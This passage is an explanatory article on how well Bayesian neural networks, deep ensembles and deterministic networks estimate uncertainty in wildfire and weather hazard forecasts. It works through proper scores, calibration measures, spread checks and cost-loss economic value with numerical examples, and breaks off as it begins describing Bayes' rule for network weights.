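# Bayesian Neural Networks and Deep Ensembles for Forecasting Natural Hazards: How Reliable Are Their Uncertainty Estimates?

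## Probability forecasts of rare events and how they are checked

A wildfire forecast usually covers a small area for one day, such as a square kilometre of Greek hillside in July. Even when the grass is parched, the humidity is low and the wind is strong, most such hillsides do not burn the next day. A few do, because a power line sparks or someone drops a cigarette, and weather stations and satellites cannot identify those hillsides beforehand. A plain "fire" or "no fire" forecast will therefore often be wrong, however skilled the forecaster. A probability is more useful, and the same is true for flash floods, severe storms and earthquakes. Researchers now often get these probabilities from neural networks, and use Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles to estimate how far a user can trust each one.

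*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (Kondylatos, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) uses Mesogeos, a data set of daily records for one-kilometre cells around the Mediterranean from 2006 to 2022. The data set includes 25,722 fires, about one for every two million fire-free cell-days. Temperature and humidity help to distinguish cell-days with fires from those without, but their distributions overlap substantially, and many cells as hot and dry as the burning ones did not burn.

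A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. For each cell, the network in that study takes in 45 days of weather, soil and vegetation readings, together with fixed facts such as slope and distance from roads. It passes them through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the outputs for past cell-days move towards 1 where a fire broke out and towards 0 where none did. A deterministic network has one fixed set of weights, so it always gives the same output for the same input. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights and averages the predictions from many weight settings. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks of the same design, each trained separately from a different random start.

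### Chance and ignorance

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about whether a hillside will burn. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, such as whether someone drops a cigarette, and more training data can't reduce it, given the inputs the model sees. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data or a better model could reduce it. If a heatwave brings hotter and drier air than any summer in the training records, several equally good networks may give quite different probabilities for the same hillside, because the records don't show which network is right in those conditions. Kondylatos and colleagues attribute the epistemic uncertainty in their own task to the scarcity of fires and to shifts in temperature and humidity between years, seasons and countries.

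The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on a model's inputs. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, a paper on a Google DeepMind weather model, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) define aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible randomness "from the perspective of a model". A network with live data on power-line faults could predict some ignitions that appear random given weather data alone.

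Ten networks can give a hillside an average fire probability of 5% because they all predict 5%, or because nine predict 1% and the tenth predicts 41%. A fire chief who has to decide tonight, with no way to learn more, has the same 5% to act on in both cases. The disagreement matters if the chief can wait, phone a local ranger or send up a drone. However BNNs and ensembles quantify this disagreement, the averaged probability still has to hold up when checked.

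### Why calibration is not enough

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. A single forecast can't show this, because a hillside either burns on a given day or does not. Checks have to pool many forecasts, and the result holds only for the population they came from. This matters for wildfire networks, which are usually trained, and often tested, on samples with far more fires than the landscape has, and so can give inflated probabilities.

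Suppose a fire service divides its region into districts and fires break out on 3% of district-days. A forecaster who announces 3% for every district every day is perfectly calibrated, but gives the service no reason to send a crew to one district rather than another. These forecasts lack sharpness because they never move away from the average frequency towards 0 or 1. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) cites the usual goal in weather forecasting of making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

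Counting correct yes-or-no calls does not help, since a permanent "no fire" is right 97% of the time. Nor does the average absolute gap between forecast and outcome. With a 3% event that gap is smallest, on average, for a forecaster who announces 0% every day. Forecasters avoid the trap by using proper scores, whose expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probabilities. The Brier score is the oldest of these in common use. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a fire and 0 for none:

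$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. If fires occur 3% of the time, a constant 3% forecast has an expected score of $0.03 \times 0.97^2 + 0.97 \times 0.03^2 = 0.0291$. On a scale from 0 to 1 this looks excellent, but only because fires are rare.

A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 makes the score easier to read. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra in a few lines. Group the forecasts by their value $p_k$, let $w_k$ be the share of forecasts in group $k$, and let $q_k$ be the frequency of fire in that group. The average squared error within the group is

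$$q_k(p_k-1)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k).$$

Summing over the groups splits the score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Here, reliability is the average of $(p_k - q_k)^2$ over the groups, weighted by $w_k$. Resolution is the average of $(q_k - \bar{y})^2$ with the same weights, where $\bar{y}$ is the overall frequency of fire. Uncertainty is $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$.

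The reliability term penalizes miscalibration, so it is zero for a calibrated forecaster. Resolution measures how well the forecaster has sorted the days into groups with different fire frequencies. The uncertainty term depends only on the base rate, which is how often the event happens in the population where the forecast will be used. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) notes that the uncertainty term equals the Brier score of always forecasting the long-run average, and that a useful forecast's resolution must exceed its reliability penalty.

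Suppose 300 fires occur in 10,000 district-days. A better forecaster picks out 1,000 dangerous days and gives each a 21% probability of fire, and 210 fires occur on them. The other 9,000 days get 1% and have 90 fires. An overconfident forecaster picks out the same 1,000 days but gives them 50%. The table compares both with the constant forecast. Its last two columns show log loss and expected calibration error, both defined below.

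| Forecast | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Log loss | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.0291 | 0.135 | 0 |
| 21% on 1,000 days, 1% on the rest | 0 | 0.0036 | 0.0255 | 0.102 | 0 |
| 50% on the same 1,000 days, 1% on the rest | 0.0084 | 0.0036 | 0.0339 | 0.120 | 0.029 |

The overconfident forecaster is sharper than the better forecaster but has the same resolution, because sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while resolution also depends on the outcomes. The overconfident forecaster has a worse Brier score than someone who forecasts 3% every day.

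Raw Brier scores from different data sets are not comparable. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) decomposes the scores of solar-flare forecasts. Flares occurred in about 30% of the cases, so the uncertainty term is 0.211. A score of 0.15 would show skill in forecasting these flares but would be very poor for the fires in the district example. At the Mesogeos fire rate, a forecast of zero everywhere would get a raw Brier score of 0.0000005. Meteorologists therefore often report the Brier skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the forecast's Brier score to the score from always forecasting the long-run average. The better forecaster above has a skill score of about 0.12.

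Log loss, also called negative log likelihood, is another proper score:

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

Log loss differs from the Brier score mostly in how it treats small probabilities. If a cell burns after a forecast of 0.1%, the squared error is 0.998, and after a forecast of 0.01% it is 0.9998, so the Brier score hardly separates the two. The log penalties are 6.9 and 9.2, and a forecast of exactly zero for a fire that happens makes the log loss infinite. This is sensible when the events are rare and dangerous, but it also means that one wrong label can dominate the result. Lane (2025) raises this objection in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* for data with errors in the records. In the table, log loss ranks the overconfident forecaster ahead of the constant forecast, and the Brier score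 does the reverse. Both scores are proper, which guarantees that the true probabilities get the best expected score but does not settle the order of two imperfect forecasts.

Wind speed, river level and temperature need a score for numbers rather than events. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies the Brier idea to every possible threshold. For each value $z$ it takes the squared difference between the forecast probability $F(z)$ that the quantity will be at most $z$ and the outcome (1 if it was, 0 if not), and adds these up over all $z$:

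$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z) - \mathbb{1}[z \ge y]\big)^2\,dz$$

For an ensemble of $M$ forecasts $x_1,\dots,x_M$ this equals the mean distance from the members to the observed value, minus half the mean distance between members:

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m |x_m - y| - \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{m,m'}|x_m - x_{m'}|$$

If three members forecast gusts of 20, 25 and 30 metres per second and the observed gust is 28, the CRPS is about 2.1 metres per second. A single forecast of 25 would have a CRPS of 3, its absolute error. Like the Brier score, CRPS combines accuracy and calibration in one number, so a low value does not mean the spread is right.

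### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Forecasters check calibration alone with a reliability diagram. They sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and plot the observed frequency in each bin against the average forecast. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the forecasts were too high. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, examined 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. On days when 17% to 38% of the ensemble members predicted rain, it rained only 12.5% of the time.

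In the same paper, diagrams for a statistically corrected version of the Niamey forecasts look drastically different with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, although the data are identical. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore propose letting an algorithm choose the bins, under the single condition that the observed frequency must not fall as the forecast rises.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one figure. It is the average gap between forecast and frequency over the bins, weighted by the share $p_b$ of forecasts in each:

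$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} p_b\,|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b|$$

Here $\bar{c}_b$ is the mean forecast in bin $b$ and $\bar{y}_b$ is the observed frequency. Machine learning papers report ECE more often than any other calibration measure, but it is poorly suited to rare events. The constant forecast gets the best possible ECE, zero, even though it is useless. Lane notes that ECE also depends on the scale of the probabilities. A forecast of 0.1% for something that happens 1% of the time is wrong by a factor of ten but adds at most 0.009 to the ECE. At the event rates in Mesogeos, a network that overstated the danger tenfold in every cell would have an ECE of 0.0000045. ECE also tends to shrink as the test set grows, which makes it harder to compare studies.

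The choice of bins also affects the measured calibration error. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of hospital data, found that fewer bins can hide local miscalibration, while more bins give noisier estimates. With every choice of bins, the error was much larger for patients who had the condition than for those who did not, so the small overall error mostly reflected the majority without it. For cautious uses, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, suggests the maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst bin, but with rare events that bin often contains very few cases.

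Many papers, including that of Kondylatos and colleagues, compute expected calibration error (ECE) on the model's confidence in whichever outcome it rates more likely, so a 10% chance of fire counts as 90% confidence in "no fire". This variant is a particular problem in hazard work because it can let errors cancel. Suppose half the forecasts are 10% and fires follow 5% of the time, while the other half are 90% and fires follow 85% of the time. Every forecast is five percentage points too high. But confidence is always 90%, and the more likely outcome happens 95% of the time in one half and 85% in the other, which averages to 90%, so the ECE is zero.

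### Checking the spread

Neither ECE nor the Brier score tests whether the spread of an ensemble means anything. For numerical forecasts the usual check is the spread-skill ratio. *GenCast* (2023), the paper on an earlier Google DeepMind weather model, defines it as

$$\text{Ratio} = \sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}}\;\frac{\text{spread}}{\text{error of the ensemble mean}}$$

where spread is the square root of the average ensemble variance, error is the root mean squared error, and the factor in front corrects for a finite number of members. A ratio below 1 points to an ensemble that is too narrow and so overconfident, and a ratio above 1 to one that is too wide. The logic requires each member to be a possible outcome, such as a temperature. A wildfire ensemble whose members are probabilities does not qualify. The outcome there is 0 or 1, so most of the error is chance, and even an ideal set of networks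 would have a ratio far below 1.

Because the ratio is computed from averages, spread that is too small in one region can offset spread that is too large in another. If the typical error is 2 degrees everywhere, and the ensemble variance is 1 in the north and 7 in the south, the average variance is 4 and the ratio is 1, even though the spread is half what it should be in the north and about a third too large in the south.

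Dirkson and Buehner show that a subtler cancellation can happen at a single place. In one of their simulations the average forecast was right, but the members varied far too much from day to day, with a variance of 4 against a true variance of 1. The covariance between members, which grows with the size of their swings, was also too high, at 3.3 against 1.8 between a member and the truth. Twice that gap equals the excess variance of 3, so the two faults cancelled and spread equalled error. The rank histogram, which shows where the observed value falls among the sorted members, was flat, as it should be for a good ensemble. Yet the forecast probabilities for an event with a 5% base rate were much too high. A similar pattern appeared in the operational Canadian ensemble's five-day forecasts of summer temperature in the south-eastern United States. Once the researchers had removed the average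 bias, spread matched error, but the ensemble still gave too high a probability to the hottest 5% of days. Dirkson and Buehner add that an ensemble with less spread than error sometimes needs even less spread, so tuning by the ratio of spread to error can make forecasts worse.

The discard test suits networks that forecast events. Kondylatos and colleagues rank all forecasts by their estimated uncertainty, remove the most uncertain tenth, recalculate the error on the remainder, and repeat. If the uncertainty estimates are informative, the error should fall at each step. Because the test depends only on the ranking, multiplying every uncertainty by a hundred would not change the result, so a steady fall in error is not evidence that the uncertainties are the right size.

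The test can also be easy to pass when events are rare. In the district example, a forecaster with no knowledge of epistemic uncertainty could label the 1,000 high-danger days as uncertain. Discarding those days would lower the Brier score from 0.0255 for all days to 0.0099 for the remaining days, even though the discarded days contain 210 of the 300 fires.

Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, compared calibration measures for numerical predictions on real and synthetic data and found that the measures frequently gave conflicting results for the same model. They warn that this makes cherry-picking possible. A study that reports only one favourable measure therefore deserves some suspicion.

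### What a forecast is worth

Scores treat all users alike, and users differ in what a false alarm costs them. Meteorologists have long handled this with a simple model. Preparing for an event costs $C$. Failing to prepare, if the event comes, means a loss $L$ that preparation would have avoided. Someone who does not prepare expects to lose $pL$, where $p$ is the probability of the event, so it pays to act whenever

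$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

Suppose an extra crew on standby costs €2,000 per district-day and would prevent €40,000 of damage if a fire broke out. The ratio of cost to prevented damage is 0.05, so putting the crew on standby saves money on average whenever the probability of fire exceeds 5%. If the forecast probabilities are poorly calibrated, the service can lose money by following this rule, either by paying for crews on days when the risk is too low or by going without them when the risk is high enough.

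Relative economic value turns this into a measure of the forecast. It is the money a forecast saves, scaled so that the long-run average forecast scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1:

$$\text{Value} = \frac{E_{\text{average}} - E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{average}} - E_{\text{perfect}}}$$

Each $E$ is the total expense under that forecast. With only the 3% average, the service should never send the crew, since 3% is below 5%. The 300 fires over 10,000 district-days then cost it €12 million. With the better forecaster's probabilities, it sends crews on 1,000 days for €2 million and loses €3.6 million to the 90 fires on other days, for a total of €5.6 million. With perfect foresight it would spend €0.6 million. The value is $(12 - 5.6)/(12 - 0.6)$, or about 0.56.

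The same forecast has no value to a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.005, who would prepare every day anyway, or to one with a ratio of 0.25, who would never prepare. Value therefore varies with the cost-loss ratio. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) notes that it always peaks for the user whose ratio equals the base rate, so smaller ratios matter for rarer events. *GenCast* gives 0.01 to 0.2 as the typical range of ratios for severe weather.

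Probability forecasts offer the most over a single forecast in that range. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a deterministic forecast of unusual warmth one day ahead had value only for cost-loss ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble had value from 0.01 to 0.71. The models in *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) had little or no value for precipitation and wind speed at ratios below 0.01.

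*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) cites the result that a forecast's value summed over all users equals its Brier skill score if the users' cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Real users of hazard warnings have ratios clustered near 0, so a model can have a better Brier score than another model and still be less valuable to them.

Many published value curves show potential value, which can hide miscalibration. *GenCast* tries every probability threshold for each user and reports the best result, on the grounds that the user could recalibrate the forecast first. The reported value can therefore never fall below zero. With the overconfident forecaster from before, a user with a ratio of 0.3 who takes the 50% forecasts at face value prepares on 1,000 days but sees only 210 fires. This user's actual value is about −0.43, much worse than having no forecast,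 while the potential value is 0.

*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) makes the related criticism that relative economic value does not account for whether the costs a user anticipates match the costs that follow. The measure also covers only a yes-or-no choice with one fixed cost and one fixed loss, whereas a fire service on a dry day has to decide how many crews to send and to which districts.

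## What a single deterministic network can and cannot say about chance

An ordinary neural network always gives the same output for the same input, but a fixed output can still describe randomness. For example, a table that lists a probability of 1/6 for each face of a die completely describes the die's randomness. Whether a network's output can do the same depends on what it represents, which depends largely on the loss function, the error score that training reduces. Researchers who propose ensembles or other probabilistic methods often start from the claim that an ordinary network cannot represent randomness. In *A probabilistic approach to wildfire spread prediction*, Yu, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) write that deterministic techniques "fail to capture this stochastic behaviour" of spreading fires.

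### Squared error gives an average

Consider a network that forecasts the day's strongest gust at a weather station, with squared error as its loss function. Take all the days with the same input $x$, which the network therefore cannot distinguish. The gust $Y$ still varies between them. If $m(x)$ is its average over those days and $a$ is the network's output, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-a)^2 \mid x\big] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x) + \big(m(x)-a\big)^2.$$

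The cross term drops out because $Y - m(x)$ averages zero. The variance does not depend on $a$, and the remaining term is zero when $a = m(x)$. Training therefore pushes the output towards the conditional mean, the average outcome given the input. The network has no output for the variance, which measures how much outcomes vary by chance around that mean.

Suppose a storm will either hit a station with gusts of 40 metres per second or pass by with gusts of 10, with equal chances. The best single forecast under squared error is 25, which is wrong in both cases. A road authority that closes a bridge when the forecast reaches 30 would leave it open, despite a 50% chance of dangerous gusts.

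On a map, the same averaging happens at every point and causes blur. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, show why in two lines. Let the true value have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the forecast have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ with the truth. The expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2 + 1 - 2\sigma\rho,$$

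which is lowest at $\sigma = \rho$. If the weather is only partly predictable, with a correlation of 0.5, the best forecast has half the natural variability. It has an expected error of 0.75, while a forecast with realistic variability has an error of 1.

A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place is penalised twice, once where it predicted the storm and again where the storm really was. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) calculates its size for a wave-like feature of amplitude $A$. If the forecast shifts the wave by an angle $\varphi$, where 360 degrees is a full wavelength, the mean squared error is $A^2(1-\cos\varphi)$. If the forecast leaves the wave out, the error is only $A^2/2$. A forecast that misplaces a storm system with a wavelength of 200 kilometres by 50 kilometres is a quarter of a wavelength out, so its error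 is twice that of a forecast with no storm. For a planetary wave 8,000 kilometres long, the same 50-kilometre shift adds almost no error. Training a network on squared error therefore removes small, violent features first.

For example, three and a half days before storm Eunice in February 2022, GraphCast, a deterministic weather model from Google DeepMind, produced a forecast of the storm that was too weak and too smooth. Subich and colleagues put the model's effective resolution, roughly the finest scale at which its maps vary as much as real weather, at 1,250 kilometres, although its grid cells are about 28 kilometres wide. They retrained it with a loss that scores the strength of features separately from their position, which improved the effective resolution to 160 kilometres. The new maps look more like real weather and give better predictions of extreme wind. But each forecast is still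 a single map, with no indication of how likely it is.

### Log loss gives a probability

A fire classifier usually trains on log loss. Among cell-days with the same input, let $q$ be the share that burn and $p$ the network's output. The expected log loss and its derivative are

$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p), \qquad L'(p) = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}.$$

The derivative is negative when $p$ is below $q$ and positive when $p$ is above it, so the loss has a single minimum at $p = q$. A network that reaches this minimum outputs 4% for conditions in which 4% of cells burn, so its one fixed number already expresses chance. Squared error has the same minimum when the outcome is 0 or 1, because the average of such an outcome is its probability.

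Yu and colleagues simulated fires in the landscapes of two Californian wildfires, the Chimney and Ferguson fires. In the simulator, fire spreads at random from a burning cell to its neighbours, with probabilities that depend on vegetation, wind and slope. They trained the same network design in two ways to predict which cells would have burned 20 hours later. One version was deterministic and minimised squared error. The other was a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a different possible fire map on each run, and they averaged its runs. To test both versions, they ran the simulator 50 times from each starting state and recorded the share of runs in which each cell burned. With 900 simulated fires for training, the mean squared difference between the predictions and these shares on the Chimney landscape was 0.0143 for the deterministic version and 0.0053 for the diffusion model.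 On the Ferguson landscape, the figures were 0.0292 and 0.0081.

Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to the diffusion model's ability to capture randomness. But the share of runs in which a cell burns estimates a conditional mean, the prediction that minimizes expected squared error. An ideal deterministic network would output the true probabilities, and no average of diffusion samples could be expected to beat it on this score. The deterministic network did worse because it had learned the probabilities badly. With about 84 million weights and at most 900 simulated fires, overfitting is a plausible reason. In a variant of the experiment with a simpler network and 200 or fewer fires, however, diffusion training failed to converge and the deterministic version did better.

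The minimum at $p = q$ also requires training to weight fires and non-fires equally. If each fire counts $w$ times as much as a non-fire, the best output becomes $wq/(wq + 1 - q)$. With $w = 3$, the best output is 11% for conditions in which 4% of cells burn. Kondylatos and colleagues weight their loss by burned area to make large fires count for more, so even a perfectly trained network need not output the frequency of fire.

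### Overconfidence

The derivation assumes that the network is trained on the frequency $q$, but the training data contain each cell-day only once, labelled as burned or not burned. A network with enough weights can memorise these labels, and its training loss then keeps falling as its outputs approach 0 and 1.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) made this problem widely known in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They compared image classifiers on photographs in 100 categories. A 5-layer network from 1998 had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but had an average confidence much higher than its accuracy. Increasing either depth or width made calibration worse. Late in training, the large network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss on them rose. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network classifies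 nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the training loss further only by becoming more confident.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) give a more general account in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, proving that a forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs would lower its expected loss. If fires follow only 5% of a network's 10% forecasts, for example, changing those forecasts to 5% would lower the loss. A few extra layers can carry out such a relabelling if it is smooth, so a large, well-trained network should already include it. But training lowers the loss on the training data, which can differ from the expected loss. The older image classifiers fitted small data sets almost perfectly, and their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images. With very large data sets, the two losses are nearly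 equal.

Small models can fail for a different reason. In an example from the same paper, an event never happens when the input is below −1, happens half the time between −1 and 1, and always happens above 1. Logistic regression fits a single S-shaped curve, so its predicted probabilities rise across the middle range, where the true probability is 0.5 throughout. Lane also cites a proof that some classifiers are overconfident even with few parameters and plenty of data.

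Later work has not confirmed that newer networks are generally overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that calibration was not generally worse in recent or more accurate image classifiers, and that a network's design mattered more than its size. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that current image classifiers tend to be underconfident on images like those they were trained on. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had an expected calibration error of 0.094, against 0.038 for an older, less accurate model. Temperature scaling, which rescales all of a network's outputs with one fitted number, cut ConvNeXt's calibration error to 0.016.

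Hekler and colleagues found a different pattern on four sets of medical images. Convolutional networks, an older design, were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation. Hazard data have few events, two outcomes and unbalanced classes, so they resemble these medical sets more than they resemble millions of web photographs. It is safest to check each hazard network on its own data. The deterministic fire network of Kondylatos and colleagues was overconfident at every level of confidence, with an expected calibration error of 0.031, and a large share of its outputs were close to certainty.

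A network can also be overconfident on inputs unlike its training data. Lane describes research that attributes this to the piecewise linear functions inside many networks. Beyond the range of the training data, a network's raw score keeps rising or falling along a straight line, pushing the probability toward 0 or 1. A fire classifier can therefore make its most confident predictions on days hotter than any on record, for which it has the least evidence.

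### The evidence behind a probability

Even a well-calibrated probability does not show how much evidence lies behind it. Suppose two cell-days both get a fire probability of 4%. In the training records, 5,000 days resembled the conditions in cell A, and 200 of them had fires. Only 25 days resembled the conditions in cell B, and one had a fire. The standard error of an observed frequency $p$ over $n$ days is

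$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is about 0.3 percentage points for cell A and about 4 for cell B. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3.5% to 4.6% for A, and from 0.1% to 20% for B. If one more similar day brought a fire in each case, the estimate for A would move from 4% to 4.02%, while the estimate for B would jump to 7.7%.

A network does not count similar days in this way, because it also learns from days with only somewhat similar conditions. But log loss is lowest at the observed frequency whether that frequency comes from 25 days or 5,000, so a network with a single output cannot show how much data its forecast is based on.

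*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck. A network might give each answer a probability of 50% because people are evenly split, or because they all agree but the network has had too little training to learn which answer they give. Knowing one person's answer is enough to predict the next person's if everyone agrees, but does not help if people are split. The two explanations therefore give the same probabilities for one answer but different probabilities for a pair of answers.

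### Which cells burn together

The same problem affects maps. Suppose a network gives each of ten neighbouring cells a 4% fire probability. If the cells burn independently, the chance that at least one burns is $1 - 0.96^{10}$, or about 34%, and all ten will almost never burn together. If any fire would spread to all ten cells, the chance of a fire is 4%. The expected number of burned cells is 0.4 either way. A fire service would want a patrol in the first case and a large reserve in the second, but the ten probabilities do not show which case applies.

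*From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) compares two forecasters of coin tosses. One thinks the coin lands heads two times in three. The other thinks it always lands on the same side, and that this side is heads with probability two thirds. They give the same forecast for any single toss, but the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of about 1 in 59,000, while the second gives it 1 in 3.

Multiplying the separate cell probabilities assumes that the cells are independent, which can lead to poor decisions. Osband and colleagues prove that, for some decisions, a model with a small log loss on single cases leads to choices no better than random guessing. They also prove that a small log loss on joint outcomes guarantees choices close to the best possible.

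A deterministic network can still predict probabilities for several cells together if its designers train it to do so. It could output the probability of at least one fire in the district, or the probability of each of the 1,024 possible patterns in ten cells. But predicting every pattern doesn't scale to large maps. The maps in the experiment by Yu and colleagues have 4,096 cells, so the number of possible patterns has more than 1,200 digits.

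### Remedies within one network

Designers can give one network more outputs. In the gust example, it could output a variance $s$ as well as a mean $m$, with the loss

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log s + \frac{(Y-m)^2}{2s}.$$

This is the log loss for a bell curve, apart from a constant. For a given $m$, the best $s$ is the average squared distance of the gusts from $m$, so the network learns how large its errors tend to be under each set of conditions. For the storm that may or may not hit, it would output a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 15. The forecast now includes chance, but its shape is wrong because it puts a 26% probability on gusts between 20 and 30, and no gusts in that range will occur.

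A mixture density output solves this by combining several bell curves:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(y;\,\mu_j, s_j).$$

The network outputs the mean $\mu_j$, variance $s_j$ and weight $\pi_j$ of each curve. For the storm, it could place half the weight near 10 and half near 40. *Prescribed Fire Modeling using Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning for Land Management* (2023) uses such a mixture for fuel density in deliberately lit fires, and a Poisson distribution, which suits counts, for the number of cells that ignite. These outputs describe one quantity at a time, so they do not show which cells burn together.

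For a yes-or-no event, a predicted variance can reduce a network's overconfidence, but it cannot be checked against outcomes. Kondylatos and colleagues tested a network that predicts a mean and a spread for the raw score of each class. It adds random noise of that size to the scores many times, converts each result to a probability and averages the probabilities. Its expected calibration error was 0.022, compared with 0.031 for the deterministic network. The averaging makes extreme probabilities more moderate. In a simplified version with one raw score, a score of 4 corresponds to a probability of 98%, but with noise of standard deviation 2 the average is about 93%. The log loss of the averaged forecast depends only on this average, and many combinations of mean and spread give the same one, so the records of which cells burned cannot show whether the predicted spread is right. The probability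 $p$ of a fire already determines the variance of the yes-or-no outcome, which is $p(1-p)$.

Maps need a different remedy, which is to give the network random noise as an extra input. Its weights stay fixed, but each new draw of noise gives a different map. To train their diffusion model, Yu and colleagues mixed noise into the simulated fire map for the next time step and trained the network to estimate that noise from the mixture and the current fire map. To make a forecast, the model starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise in 50 steps. A single run gives a nearly black-and-white map of one possible fire. From many runs, a fire service can estimate the probability that each cell burns and how often groups of cells burn together. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Localized Wildfire Spread Based on Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) uses a related method to generate maps of when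 a fire will reach each place, and some recent weather models, including that of Alet and colleagues, also use random noise.

Noise of this kind reproduces the variation in the training data but does not show how different the network might have been with other data, which is what separates cell A from cell B. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question and gives it one answer while it predicts the other. The more the first answer improves the second prediction, the less the model had learned about the question. This works for drawings, which any number of people can label, but a hillside on a given day has only one outcome. A developer would have to pair similar cell-days and decide what counts as similar.

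Osband and colleagues attach a small extra network, called an epinet, to an ordinary one. The epinet takes a random input and has some fixed random weights, so before training its outputs vary from one random input to the next. The researchers intend training to remove this variation only where the data determine the answer. On a standard set of photographs, the combination predicted pairs of labels better than an ensemble of 100 networks, using less computation than two networks.

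### What survives of the claim

In their *Response to the associate editor*, Yu and colleagues made the narrower claim that conventional deterministic models "typically predict only the mean of possible scenarios" and so cannot capture extreme fires. For a single cell, the mean is the probability of burning, so no information about chance is lost. The objection is sound for the fire as a whole, because the probabilities in a map add up to the expected burned area but don't give the chance that the fire will burn more than twice that area.

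The claim is also right about epistemic uncertainty. With one outcome per cell-day, log loss rewards only the right probability, so it does not train a deterministic network to distinguish a 4% based on 5,000 days from a 4% based on 25. One way to reveal the difference is to compare the outputs of different sets of weights that fit the same records about equally well, but a deterministic network has only one set.

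## How Bayesian networks and deep ensembles produce an uncertainty estimate

Bayesian networks and deep ensembles use several sets of weights, instead of the single set in a deterministic network. Both methods run the network with each set on the same input, average the outputs to get the forecast, and use the differences between the outputs to estimate epistemic uncertainty. They differ in how they find the sets of weights and in how much computing they need.

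### Bayes' rule for weights

A Bayesian network starts from a prior $p(w)$, a probability distribution over the weights $w$ that its designers choose before training. A common choice is a bell curve around zero for each weight. Bayes' rule then updates the prior with the training data $D$:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The result, $p(w \mid D)$, is the posterior. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the observed outcomes. For a fire classifier, it is the product of $p_i$ for every cell-day that burned and $1-p_i$ for every cell-day that did not. Its logarithm is minus the log loss times the number of cell-days, so a lower log loss means a higher likelihood.

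Ordinary training already uses part of this rule. Minimising log loss plus a penalty on large weights finds the single most probable $w$ under a Gaussian prior, as Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) point out in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*. A Bayesian network also keeps the other plausible values of $w$.

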